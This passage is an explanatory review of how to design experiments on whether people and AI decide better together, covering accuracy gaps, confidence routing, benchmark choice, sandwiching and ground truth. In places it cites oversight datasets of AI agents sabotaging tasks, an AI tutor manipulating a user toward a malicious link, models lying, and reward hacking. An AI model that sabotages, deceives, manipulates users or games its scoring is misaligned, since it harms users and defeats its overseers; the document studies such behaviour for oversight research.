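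The break-even formula may explain why earlier studies found a benefit from explanations. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it is right. They lose a tenth of the opportunity and avoid a tenth of the risk, so their score changes by a tenth of the AI's lead. With a 15-point lead, they gain 1.5 points without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. With no lead, the extra deference gains them nothing, so similar human and AI accuracy is a good setting for testing judgement.

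Equal human and AI accuracy is a poor setting for predicting performance in practice. Suppose a researcher takes the 100-case example and raises the proportion of AI errors until the human and the AI both score 66.3%. The opportunity and the risk are now both about 18 points. The person who corrects the AI in 30% of the opportunity cases and wrongly overrules it in 20% of the risk cases scores 68.1%, which counts as complementary performance. With the same behaviour, she scored 2.2 points below the AI on the original cases.

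Researchers can correct for this by measuring people's accuracy separately on cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong, then weighting the two figures by how often each kind of case occurs in practice. The correction assumes that people would treat the advice the same way if errors were rarer, which is doubtful when they can see the AI fail. When Bansal and colleagues gave feedback after each case, some participants reported that they stopped trusting the AI after a few mistakes.

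When the human and the AI are similarly accurate, a failure to improve team performance is more likely to generalize to larger accuracy gaps than a success is. Bansal and colleagues reasoned that if explanations cannot add value when accuracy is similar, they are even less likely to produce complementary performance when one party is much stronger.

Equal accuracy also doesn't determine the size of the opportunity. If a person and an AI are each right on 84% of cases, the opportunity can range from zero, when they make the same errors, to 16 points, when they never err on the same case. The book reviews contained few cases that the AI got right and people found hard. Help with confidence scores raised accuracy on them by only 2.2% relative to unaided people, compared with 20.1% on the LSAT questions. A study that matches accuracy should therefore also report the opportunity and the risk.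 It should check the match in the main experiment too, since unaided accuracy on beer reviews was 87% in the pilot but 82% in the final study.

### Keeping the natural lead

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) used tasks on which an AI would usually beat ordinary people, and did not equalise their accuracy. GPT-5-mini and 420 online raters answered 1,886 questions from nine datasets. The AI's answer was the most common of 20 attempts, and the human answer was the most common of three raters' answers. Raters could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI exclusively, so the "human alone" answers may include some help from AI.

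On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, the AI scored 98.3% and the raters 81.7%. The AI made three errors in 180 test questions, so human input could have added at most 1.7 points. The researchers left this dataset out of their analysis of how to combine human and AI answers. Excluding it is reasonable when testing a method, but it raises the average opportunity from below 8% to 8.9%.

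The results below are from the remaining 952 test questions. The last three datasets contain transcripts of AI assistants, and the rater judged whether the assistant behaved suspiciously. The risk and the ratio are calculated from the published accuracies and ceilings.

| Dataset | Human | AI | Opportunity | Risk | Risk ÷ opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 69.4% | 86.7% | 6.1 | 23.3 | 3.8 |
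| QuALITY (long stories) | 61.1% | 80.6% | 8.9 | 28.3 | 3.2 |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 29.7% | 61.6% | 6.9 | 38.8 | 5.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 44.3% | 68.2% | 10.2 | 34.1 | 3.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 12.5% | 19.3% | 5.7 | 12.5 | 2.2 |
| Hidden Agenda (manipulative tutor) | 83.3% | 81.7% | 11.7 | 10.0 | 0.9 |
| SHADE-Arena (sabotage by an agent) | 42.2% | 57.8% | 21.9 | 37.5 | 1.7 |
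| Web of Lies (arguing for false answers) | 73.3% | 81.7% | 11.7 | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% | 8.9 | 27.9 | 3.1 |

The AI leads by about 17 points on FACTS Search and 16 on SHADE-Arena, but the opportunity is more than three times as large on SHADE-Arena, so the lead alone is a poor guide to the opportunity. On SHADE-Arena, people spotted sabotage that resembled everyday fraud, while the AI caught wrong amounts and other small deviations hidden in routine work.

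Xu and colleagues then tried confidence-based routing. The simplest version uses the AI's answer unless the AI's confidence falls below a threshold, and otherwise uses the raters' answer. They set the thresholds on 40% of the questions and tested them on the rest. The best rules scored 69.3%, which was 0.4 points higher than the AI alone. That is a net gain of four questions, although there were 85 that only the raters got right.

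The routing failed mainly because the AI was often confident when it was wrong. The rule sent only nine of those 85 questions to the raters. The AI's average confidence was 65% on the 85 questions and 77% on the questions that only it got right, but its confidence levels on the two sets overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them. Even the best possible threshold, chosen using the test answers, would have reached only 69.5%. On the three deception datasets, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

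A gain of 0.4 points is also too small for this study to detect. The researchers aimed for at least 1,500 questions because an earlier fact-checking study at Google DeepMind had found a gain of 1.6 points. They estimated a 5.4% chance that a gain of the size they observed would reach statistical significance, so the result is compatible with no gain. It also comes from one fairly small model and raters without specialist knowledge. Experts might well have a larger opportunity on the science questions.

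### Using only the cases where the AI is unsure

The same team also tested two forms of help on only the questions where the AI was least confident, which were the lowest tenth of most datasets and the lowest fifth of BIG-Bench. On the 122 such questions in the test set, the AI scored 37.7% and the raters' majority answer scored 35.2%. The AI's lead was 2.5 points, down from 19, and the ratio of risk to opportunity was about 1.2, down from 3.1.

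In the first form of help, raters saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The accuracy of individual raters rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's score. The accuracy of majority votes rose only from 35.2% to 38.5%. Most of the individual gain came from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the AI got wrong, the rise from 19.3% to 24.6% was not significant.

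Xu and colleagues see over-reliance in these results, because raters adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. But the raters were no less accurate on those questions than they were without the AI, so its help did not make them worse, though it mostly failed to make them better at catching errors.

In the second form of help, the AI split each question into about nine smaller ones and asked the rater to answer those on which its confidence was below 80%. This worked for some factual questions that needed several look-ups, but it failed every time on the deception transcripts. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The assisting AI split the case into ten questions about gardening, so no rater had to consider whether the tutor was suspicious.

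The ceiling applies to methods that choose between the AI's answer and the unaided majority's, but people who work with an AI can sometimes reach a third answer. The AI and the unaided majority both got all 11 unsure questions from Humanity's Last Exam wrong, so the ceiling was zero. With either form of help, the raters' majority got two of them right. Two questions are very thin evidence of how often this happens.

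A gain measured only on cases where the AI is unsure has to be scaled down to estimate the gain for the whole system. These 122 questions were 13% of the test set, so each point gained on them adds 0.13 points overall. Unaided raters were right and the AI was wrong on 85 questions in the full test set, but only 19 of those were among the 122. The other 66 chances for people to correct the AI were on questions where it was more confident, and a study of unsure cases cannot show whether people would catch those errors.

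### Simulating an AI or changing the model

Researchers can also write the AI's answers themselves, as Cabrera and colleagues did when they had the AI make exactly 8 errors in every 30 cases. Researchers can then show different groups the same cases with an AI that is right on 70, 85 or 95% of them. Any difference between the groups must come from the advice, whereas changing the cases would also change their difficulty.

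A researcher who simulates the AI also sets the opportunity for people to improve on its accuracy, and may set it unrealistically. Suppose unaided people get 70 of 100 cases right and the simulated AI makes 15 errors, so it is 85% accurate. If she puts all 15 errors among the 30 cases that people get wrong, the opportunity is zero and the team's ceiling is 85. If she puts them all among the 70 that people get right, the opportunity is 15 and the ceiling is 100. To make the simulation realistic, she needs to know which cases a real model gets wrong, and the false advice has to be as persuasive as a real model's errors.

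Another option is to assign people at random to a stronger or a weaker real model. ChatBench, a 2025 study of multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, did this with GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* reanalyses 2,199 of its paired answers, in which people answered alone and then again after seeing the AI's response. People scored 61.2% unaided. With GPT-4o they scored 85.1%, while the model alone scored 88.4%. With Llama they scored 79.5%, which was not significantly different from the model's 78.7%. People scored higher with the stronger model, but they also fell more clearly short of what it scored alone.

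### When the person and the AI know the same things

The opportunity also depends on whether the person has any evidence that the AI lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the marginal value of an AI as the best result achievable with both parties' information minus the best result achievable with the human's alone. The person's marginal value can be calculated the same way, by subtracting the best result achievable with the AI's information alone. If the AI's evidence already includes everything she knows, her marginal value is zero, however skilled she is.

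The ChatBench reanalysis, by the same researchers at MIT and Northwestern University, includes a model that quantifies this. In the model, the person and the AI each have a set of equally informative clues, and the overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has. The accuracy of either one working alone is Φ(√(*τ*/2)), where *τ* is the total strength of its clues and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A person who scores 70% has a *τ* of 0.55, and an AI that scores 85% has a *τ* of 2.15.

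Correlation neglect is the researchers' term for counting shared evidence twice, as the radiologists did. If a person does this and gives the AI's evidence a weight of *β*, her accuracy with its help is:

Φ( (*τ*ₕ + *βτ*ₐ) ÷ √(2(*τ*ₕ + *β*²*τ*ₐ + 2*βλτ*ₐ)) )

The subscripts h and a stand for the human and the AI. The last term under the square root is the penalty for double counting, and it grows with the overlap. With a 70% person and an 85% AI, the model gives these scores:

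| Share of the person's clues that the AI also has | She combines the evidence correctly | She counts shared clues twice | She also underweights the AI (*β* = 0.285) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| Half | 85.8% | 85.5% | 80.9% |
| All | 85.0% | 83.6% | 79.0% |

The first column of scores shows the limit set by the information alone. As the overlap in clues grows, the best possible gain over the AI shrinks from 2.7 points to zero. With no shared clues, the opportunity is 10.5 points, but gaining all of it would require knowing who was right in every disagreement. A person who weighs all the evidence perfectly gains only about a quarter of it.

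Double counting then lowers accuracy by up to 1.4 points in this example. With a weak AI, it can make a person score lower than she would alone. Someone who scores 70% alone falls to 69% if she consults an AI that scores 60% and whose advice adds no information to what she already has.

In the ChatBench data, though, people mainly made the opposite mistake of trusting the AI too little. They gave its evidence about 28.5% of the weight it deserved, the figure used in the last column. The estimated overlap was small (7% of GPT-4o's clues and 13% of Llama's), so there was little evidence to count twice. The data also ruled out complete correlation neglect, but could not show how well people allowed for the overlap.

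In a simulation, a rule chose the answer more likely to be correct whenever a person and GPT-4o disagreed, based on the person's stated confidence and the model's usual accuracy on that question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, while real people had done so in 70%. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%, just below the model's own 88.4%. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than real people, probably because people could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning.

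### Letting a formula combine the judgements

A formula that combines human and AI answers can sometimes be more accurate than the AI alone, even when the AI is more accurate than the human, as the radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues showed. Felipe Yáñez and colleagues tested this on other tasks in a 2025 paper in *Patterns*, which the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior summarised in *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*. They used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting which of two outcomes is more likely, to combine the human and machine answers according to how confident each was.

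In a simple case, a person who disagrees with the AI changes the outcome only when she is more confident than the AI. Suppose the AI gives answer A a 60% probability (odds of 1.5 to 1) and the person gives answer B 80% (4 to 1). If both are well calibrated and their evidence is independent, the formula gives odds of 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, in favor of B. If the AI had been 95% sure of A, its odds would have been 19 to 1, and the formula would have favored A.

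Yáñez and colleagues tried the method on object recognition and on BrainBench, a test of predicting the results of neuroscience experiments. In object recognition, adding human decisions to a group of machines raised accuracy even when the machines were better on average. On BrainBench, where language models outperformed human experts, adding a person helped only when the formula included confidence ratings. According to the researchers, a gain requires that confidence track accuracy and that people and machines make different errors. The deception transcripts in the study by Xu and colleagues met only the second condition, because the AI's confidence there carried no information.

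The score from this procedure can help explain assisted decisions, but it doesn't measure them, because nobody makes a final choice. An experimenter who records the confidence of unaided people and of the AI can fit a formula that combines the two on some cases and test it on others. If the formula is more accurate than the AI but assisted people are not, the people had something to add and lost it through the way they used the advice. If the formula is no more accurate than the AI either, people may have had too little to add on those cases.

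## Which tasks and cases should the study use?

In a useful task, the person and the AI make mistakes on different cases, and the researchers know the right answers. Participants also need to understand the task and be able to check the AI's advice in the time they have. If the results are to apply to radiologists, moderators or people who supervise AI systems, the task should resemble the decisions those people make. Few tasks meet all of these requirements, some of which conflict.

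### Requirements that conflict

| Requirement | What happens without it | What makes it hard to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties make errors | Nobody can improve on the party that is nearly perfect | Models keep improving, and the tasks they still fail are often too hard for participants |
| Their errors differ | The opportunity is close to zero | People and AI often learn from the same sources |
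| Participants understand the task | Some errors come from confusion about the instructions | Real decisions often need months of training |
| Participants can check the advice in time | They can only trust or distrust the AI in general | Real cases can take hours to check |
| Researchers know the answer | They cannot tell an error from a disagreement | The AI may have seen the answer too |
| The task resembles the real decision | The results may not apply to it | Realistic tasks tend to be long, specialised and disputed |

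The hardest conflict to resolve is probably between the need for known answers and the need for cases the AI gets wrong. The easiest way to get a reliable answer is to use a published one, but an AI that has read the publication, or can search for it, will seldom get the question wrong. People who supervise advanced AI, by contrast, may need to judge answers that nobody has yet confirmed.

The time limit also affects what the study measures. Advice is easiest to use when checking it takes less time than working out the answer. A lawyer can check a quotation from a contract in a minute, even if finding it would have taken her an hour. If checking takes longer than participants have, they can catch an error only from what they already know, and the experiment mostly measures how much they trust the AI.

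A task can also use the right material without having participants make the decision being studied. In some studies, for example, participants predict the AI's output, which tests whether they understand the AI but not whether they decide well with its help.

### Choosing among forty benchmarks

Shi and colleagues published their criteria for choosing tasks, along with their reasons for rejecting others. They wanted tasks that resemble the oversight of AI systems, and they screened existing benchmarks against five criteria:

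- The task reflects an oversight activity, such as auditing a model or monitoring an agent.
- At least 90% of the labels are correct, and experts or a curated answer key support them.
- A screening model scores below 70%.
- The task reflects a current or near-future use of AI.
- The terms of use permit the study.

The researchers reviewed more than forty candidates. They ran the screening model on 100 to 200 random items from each candidate that passed a first review. They most often rejected a candidate because the model did too well. For example, it scored 95.8% on a test of finding backdoors in code and 96% on examples of reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in how its work is scored. They rejected other candidates because they relied on a language model's judgements that no human had validated, or because they were unobtainable.

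Eight datasets remained, with 3,957 items in total.

| Dataset | Subject | Items |
|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench | Knowledge of different cultures | 1,227 |
| Attune | Which of two replies a user preferred | 800 |
| SafeAgent | Whether an agent's plan is safe | 640 |
| Liar's Bench | Whether a model is lying | 464 |
| BBEH-Safety | Reasoning puzzles | 300 |
| FACTS | Factual questions that need web research | 300 |
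| Diff-Aware | When groups should be treated differently | 120 |
| SHADE-Arena | Sabotage by an agent | 106 |

Shi and colleagues accepted two other datasets but later withdrew them. One was unrealistic and took raters too long, and the other largely duplicated SafeAgent. They reported both withdrawals because a team that drops datasets without saying so could keep only the ones that favour its conclusion.

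The researchers also required that each item could have an independent answer from the human, the AI and the answer key. Without this, a study cannot compare the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI. Even small differences in format can distort the comparison. Each CulturalBench item requires four true-or-false judgements, and the researchers' program at first accepted only one way of writing them. It discarded 25.8% of the unaided raters' responses but only 0.08% of those from raters whose interface split the item into smaller questions, because that interface restricted what they could type. Most of the apparent benefit of splitting the items on CulturalBench came from this error.

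On FACTS, a different error made the unaided raters look too good. Because the analysis included older data, they had about seven ratings per question, while the assisted raters had about three. Majority votes are usually more accurate with more voters, so the unaided raters appeared to be more accurate than the assisted raters. After the researchers removed the older data, the assisted raters were more accurate.

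### What the eight datasets showed

Unaided humans scored 62.5%, the AI scored 65.3%, and the ceiling was 78.0%. Both made many errors, but their errors overlapped considerably. If the errors had been unrelated, the opportunity would have been 21.7 points instead of 12.7. Some of the overlap probably arose because certain datasets were harder for both humans and the AI.

Sonnet and Gemini had even more errors in common with each other than with the humans. On the test items, always choosing the right answer when either model gave it would have produced 74.9% accuracy, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for pairing either model with the human answers. Human answers were therefore a better source of corrections than a second model, although the humans were no more accurate than the models.

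Two forms of AI help lowered human accuracy on the items the AI got wrong. On Sonnet's errors, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% when people saw Sonnet's candidate answers (top-N assistance). On Gemini's errors, it fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% when Gemini split the items into smaller questions.

The overall effect of assistance depended heavily on the task. Accuracy on Diff-Aware was more than 30 points higher with either form of help, while accuracy on FACTS was 26.3 points lower with the candidate answers. A team that had studied only one of these datasets could have concluded that assistance was very useful or very harmful. A likely cause of the FACTS result is that the assistant that suggested answers had no web search, while the model that the researchers tested alone did. Raters therefore got advice from a weaker system than the one in the AI-alone comparison.

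Shi and colleagues do not treat these differences as causal because they ran the conditions as separate studies on the recruitment site Prolific and cannot confirm from their records that assignment was random. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people supplied the unaided ratings for SafeAgent, about 175 each, while 21 other people rated the same items with candidate answers. A few unusually careful people among the 11 could have made assistance look harmful. The researchers also do not know how many unaided raters searched the web, since most tasks had no instructions about whether they could.

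### Sandwiching

Sandwiching is a way to study AI that has more knowledge than its supervisors while researchers can still get the right answers from experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021. The name refers to the AI's position between the participants, who have less knowledge than the model in some area that matters for the task, and the experts, who have more. Participants try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, including anything the experts have written. At the end, the experts judge how well the participants did.

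A study could ask people with no medical training to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting doctors or the medical literature. They would be in roughly the same position as someone supervising an AI more capable than any human expert, except that doctors could later tell the researchers where the participants went wrong.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind in a simplified form. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys took the place of experts. The researchers used two tasks on which participants lacked something they needed:

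- The MMLU questions came largely from practice exams for students and professionals, and many required specialist knowledge.
- The QuALITY questions were about stories of around 5,000 words. Reading one would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five minutes per question.

The time limit on QuALITY is a convenient way to limit what participants know. Anyone who reads the whole story can establish the answer, so the researchers know it, but participants don't have time to read it all and must rely partly on the AI. Their ignorance is artificial, though, because they would understand the story with more time, whereas another 20 minutes would not help a supervisor who lacks the training to follow a proof.

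On both tasks, people working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This was complementary performance with a stronger AI, but the experiment was small. Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions each, and the researchers excluded one person per task for doing too well unaided. On MMLU, that person scored 84%, compared with 57% for the others. On QuALITY, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both excluded people had beaten the model's best score, and sandwiching requires participants who score below the model.

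The exclusions make sense for the design's purpose, but they were based on scores from the experiment itself and left only four people per task. Researchers could instead test applicants on separate questions and set a maximum score in advance.

Later results with more elaborate methods were mixed. In their review, Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which a model trained to criticise code improved individuals' performance, but people with AI did no better than the model alone. They also report that debate between AIs helps human judges mainly when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Researchers who want to test debate therefore need a task in which the debaters know more than the judge, and their results may not apply to other tasks.

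### Fact-checking as a convenient task

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) used fact-checking to test several ways of dividing work between people and an AI. Fact-checking requires little explanation and no special training. Participants can check a statement with a web search, and large databases of labelled statements already exist. The researchers used one called FEVEROUS, for which annotators wrote statements from Wikipedia passages and tables, and other annotators labelled them.

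The researchers removed statements that lacked enough evidence, contained language errors or had answers that could change, such as a person's age. This left 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. For each statement, they took the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the words "true" and "false", then adjusted them so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% chance of being true were true.

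In July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 randomly chosen statements. They saw the AI's probability and a link to a Google search, then entered their own probability with a slider. They spent 47 seconds on an average statement and reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements, so they could often do at least some checking.

When the AI gave a probability of 50%, which gave no useful guidance, participants were right about 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. The researchers used these results to design five procedures and tested them on about 2,000 new people in September 2024. The table shows four of the procedures and the AI alone.

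| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People who know only the overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Seeing the AI's probability raised people's accuracy by 3.5 points, but they still scored slightly below the AI alone. Confidence-based routing, in which the AI decided the confident cases and people decided the rest, beat the AI alone by 1.6 points. Showing people the AI's probability on their remaining cases added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

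The researchers also estimated that participants followed the AI too little mainly because they greatly overestimated the value of their own information. Participants gave the AI's advice roughly the right weight. In the model fitted to these data, correcting the overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI's advice would add only 0.1. The radiologists in the X-ray study, by contrast, gave the AI's advice too little weight. People can therefore underuse AI advice for different reasons in different tasks and groups.

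The features that make fact-checking convenient to study also limit what we can conclude from these results. Annotators based the statements on Wikipedia, and the topics were politically neutral, so the task lacks the partisan loyalties and scarce evidence that make much public misinformation hard to judge. Participants could also search the web while the AI could not, which gave them a way to correct the AI that they might not have with a current model.

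### Natural and enriched samples of cases

After choosing a task, researchers have to decide which cases to include. A natural sample is a random selection of the cases that people would meet in practice, so the AI makes errors at its usual rate. An enriched sample contains a larger share of cases that the AI gets wrong. The fact-checking experiment used a natural sample of the claims in its database, but this was not a natural sample of the claims that professional fact-checkers receive.

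Researchers enrich samples with AI errors because a good AI makes few of them. In the 100-case example, the AI is wrong on 15% of cases, and the person alone would be right on just over half of those. A participant who judges 60 randomly chosen cases will see about nine AI errors and could correct only about five of them from her own knowledge. If half of the 60 cases are AI errors, she will see 30.

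The safest way to enrich a sample with AI errors is to start with a large pool of cases. Suppose researchers run the AI on 1,000 cases and it gets 150 wrong. They can choose 30 of the 150 errors at random and 30 of the 850 correct answers at random. Each error in the study then represents 5 errors in the pool, and each correct answer represents about 28. If the researchers pick errors by hand, they may choose the most striking ones, and they won't know how common such errors are.

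Because a language model's answers can vary between conversations, researchers should also record its advice when they select the cases. If participants query the model live, it may correctly answer some of the questions that the researchers chose because it had answered them wrong.

### Choosing questions that the AI gets wrong

An extreme form of enrichment is to use almost nothing but AI errors. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) did this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant saw six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform or the vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details they expected to be largely absent from online text, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, got the questions wrong almost every time.

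In the first experiment, some participants could ask the model each question live. The model failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used recorded answers. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically.

People without AI declined to answer much more often, on 36% of questions in the first experiment compared with 6% for people who could consult the AI. When the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, the figures were 35% and 1%. Across the experiments that scored accuracy, with no money at stake, people without AI were right on 27.5% of questions and people with access to AI on 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence with no money at stake was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

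Paying 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one raised accuracy among people with AI advice from 7–11% to 14–17%. Even with the payments, they were much less accurate than people without AI advice.

The researchers randomly assigned people to work with or without AI, so the comparison shows that access to bad advice made people less accurate. Some who would have answered correctly, or declined to answer, gave a wrong answer instead. In most studies, people who follow the AI may be making good use of an accurate adviser, but in this study following the advice almost never helped.

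Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the result cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The AI was indeed unreliable on these questions, but following it may still have been sensible from the participants' point of view, because nobody told them that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. A person who has found AI right on most factual questions has some reason to follow it on a question about a film, especially if she doesn't remember the film clearly. The experiment shows the harm this habit does when the AI is wrong, but not whether the habit is unreasonable overall.

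Researchers also cannot use the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% to estimate everyday performance. It is a loss of 18.3 points on questions where the AI is nearly always wrong, and the study has no comparable figure for questions where the AI is right. Suppose the same loss applies to all of an AI's errors. If the AI is wrong on 5% of questions, those errors lower people's overall accuracy by 0.9 points, and advice that raises their accuracy on the other 95% by one point would more than make up for it. If the AI is wrong on half of the questions, they would need a gain of more than 18.3 points on the other half.

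The selection was also specific to one model. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, all three failed on the hardest one, about a character's car, but were often right on the others. The same questions would therefore produce a sample with far fewer AI errors if a study used one of those models. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people would be equally reluctant to say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right.

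### Reweighting by the AI's error rate

The reweighting described earlier for samples with similar human and AI accuracy works for any enriched sample that includes both right and wrong advice. Let *e* be the AI's usual error rate, *p* the person's accuracy when the AI is right, and *q* her accuracy when it is wrong. Her expected accuracy is:

(1 − *e*) × *p* + *e* × *q*

The film experiments supply a value for *q* but none for *p*. An experiment on what its researchers call "cognitive surrender" supplies something close to both. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, its 359 participants followed the AI's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. If every question had two possible answers, anyone who rejected wrong advice would be right, so *p* would be 92.7% and *q* would be 20.2%. On that assumption, the same behaviour gives these scores:

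| AI's error rate | AI alone | Person with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 56.5% | +6.5 |
| 15% | 85.0% | 81.8% | −3.2 |
| 5% | 95.0% | 89.1% | −5.9 |

The person beats the AI only if the AI is wrong more than about 27% of the time. This estimate holds only if the errors in the study are typical of the AI's errors and people respond to its advice the same way at every error rate.

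People may stop checking the AI's advice when errors are rare, whereas common errors give them more reason to check it and to reject it when in doubt. Suppose an AI errs on 5% of cases, and people accept 98% of its correct advice but reject only 10% of its wrong advice. They would score 93.6%, above the 89.1% that reweighting predicts, but catch only half as many of the AI's errors as predicted. Reweighting can therefore underestimate overall accuracy while overestimating how well people supervise the AI.

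Researchers can also reweight by the AI's confidence, as Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky did to predict the effect of a better model. They had already measured people's accuracy at each probability the AI displayed. They then ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with web search on 5,000 of the statements and recorded how often it gave each probability. The model alone scored 86.4%. They predicted that people who saw its probabilities would score 83.0%, and that confidence-based routing would score 86.7%. Routing would send 13.9% of statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o.

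No participant worked with the new model. The prediction assumes that people would be right 62% of the time on statements that GPT-5.6 Sol rates at 50%, as they were on statements that GPT-4o rated at 50%. But statements that a strong model cannot settle by searching the web may also be harder for people with a browser. There was a sign of this in the original experiment, where people who did not see the AI's probability scored 1.6 points higher than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people.

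Researchers can test whether the AI's error rate changes people's behaviour by randomly assigning participants to different error rates. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies, used AI advisers with inferior, average and superior accuracy. A similar design can test whether reweighting is justified. Two groups of participants could each judge 40 cases, including the same 12 test cases with the same advice, which is wrong on six of them. For one group, the advice on the other 28 cases is always right, so the overall error rate is 15%. For the other group, it is wrong on 14 of the 28, so the overall rate is 50%. Most of the test cases should come late in the session, and participants should get feedback after each case so that they can notice how often the AI fails. If the two groups accept right and wrong advice at similar rates on the test cases, reweighting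 between those error rates is reasonable. Otherwise, researchers need to test people at the error rate they expect in practice.

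## Where do the right answers come from?

To score a decision as right or wrong, researchers must compare it with an answer that the study treats as correct, called the ground truth. That answer may come from a fact that anyone can look up, an event after the decision, a more accurate test, expert opinion, or the way the researchers built the case. On some tasks, the choice of source determines whether the AI appears to help.

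| Source | Example | Realism | Coverage | Delay | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answer | A statement about a town's population, checked against official records | Low for most professional decisions | Only questions with settled answers | None | High, unless the record is wrong or out of date |
| Later outcome | Whether a released defendant returns to court | High | Only the people the judge released | Months or years | Chance and the decision itself both affect the outcome |
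| Stronger test | A laboratory examination of a growth that a doctor first judged on video | High | Only the growths that doctors removed | Days or weeks | Usually high |
| Expert consensus | Several specialists' opinions of one X-ray | High | Any case that experts can judge | Short, but experts' time is expensive | Experts can share the same mistakes |
| Constructed case | A program in which researchers planted a fault | Often low | Only the kinds of fault they thought of | None | High for the planted fault, but the program may contain others |

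A stronger test is especially useful when the AI may be better than the experts, because the answer doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the original evidence. Its weakness is that not every case gets tested. Doctors usually leave harmless-looking growths in place, so the ones they wrongly dismissed are not sent to the laboratory, and a study that uses only tested cases will contain too few of these errors. Where it is safe, researchers can test a random sample of the cases that would normally go untested.

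Even when researchers construct the cases, they may be less sure of the right answers than they think. In the hotel-review task, they know that crowdworkers invented the deceptive reviews, but they have to assume that the reviews from TripAdvisor are honest. If they tell an AI agent to sabotage a task, they still have to check that it did so. Constructed cases can also contain clues that real ones lack. Crowdworkers who invent a stay for a small fee may write differently from people a hotel pays to praise it, and an AI may learn to recognize the crowdworkers' style.

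### When the recorded outcome is a stand-in

Many decisions concern something nobody can measure directly, so researchers use a recorded outcome in its place. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) calls such an outcome a proxy. For example, the cost of care can stand in for medical need, a new arrest for reoffending, and a manager's review for job performance.

A proxy can bias a comparison towards the AI, because developers train the AI to predict the proxy while the person tries to judge what the proxy stands for. Suppose a seriously ill patient has poor access to care and therefore costs the health system little. A doctor who rates her need as high is correct, but an answer key based on costs would count the doctor as wrong and a model that predicts low costs as right.

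The decision can also change the outcome. If a doctor judges that a patient is at high risk and treats him, the treatment may prevent the illness. The record then shows no illness, so her correct judgement looks like a false alarm. Laboratory tasks such as counting objects or estimating the nutrients in a meal avoid this problem, because a participant's answer cannot change the truth. But these tasks are less like real decisions, which people often make to change what happens.

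Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues. Experimenters imagine a model that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. A perfect predictor of medical costs would still miss people who need care and don't get it, so the problem is the choice of outcome, not the model's accuracy.

Researchers can also score the same decisions against several related outcomes. Child welfare agencies, for example, may record confirmed abuse, repeat referrals, foster placements and hospital stays. If an AI does better than people on one of these outcomes and worse on the other three, that one advantage is weak evidence of better judgement. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments on human-AI decisions and found that only a small fraction examined problems of this kind.

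### Selective labels

If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether he would have returned to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. It also affects lending, since a bank cannot learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

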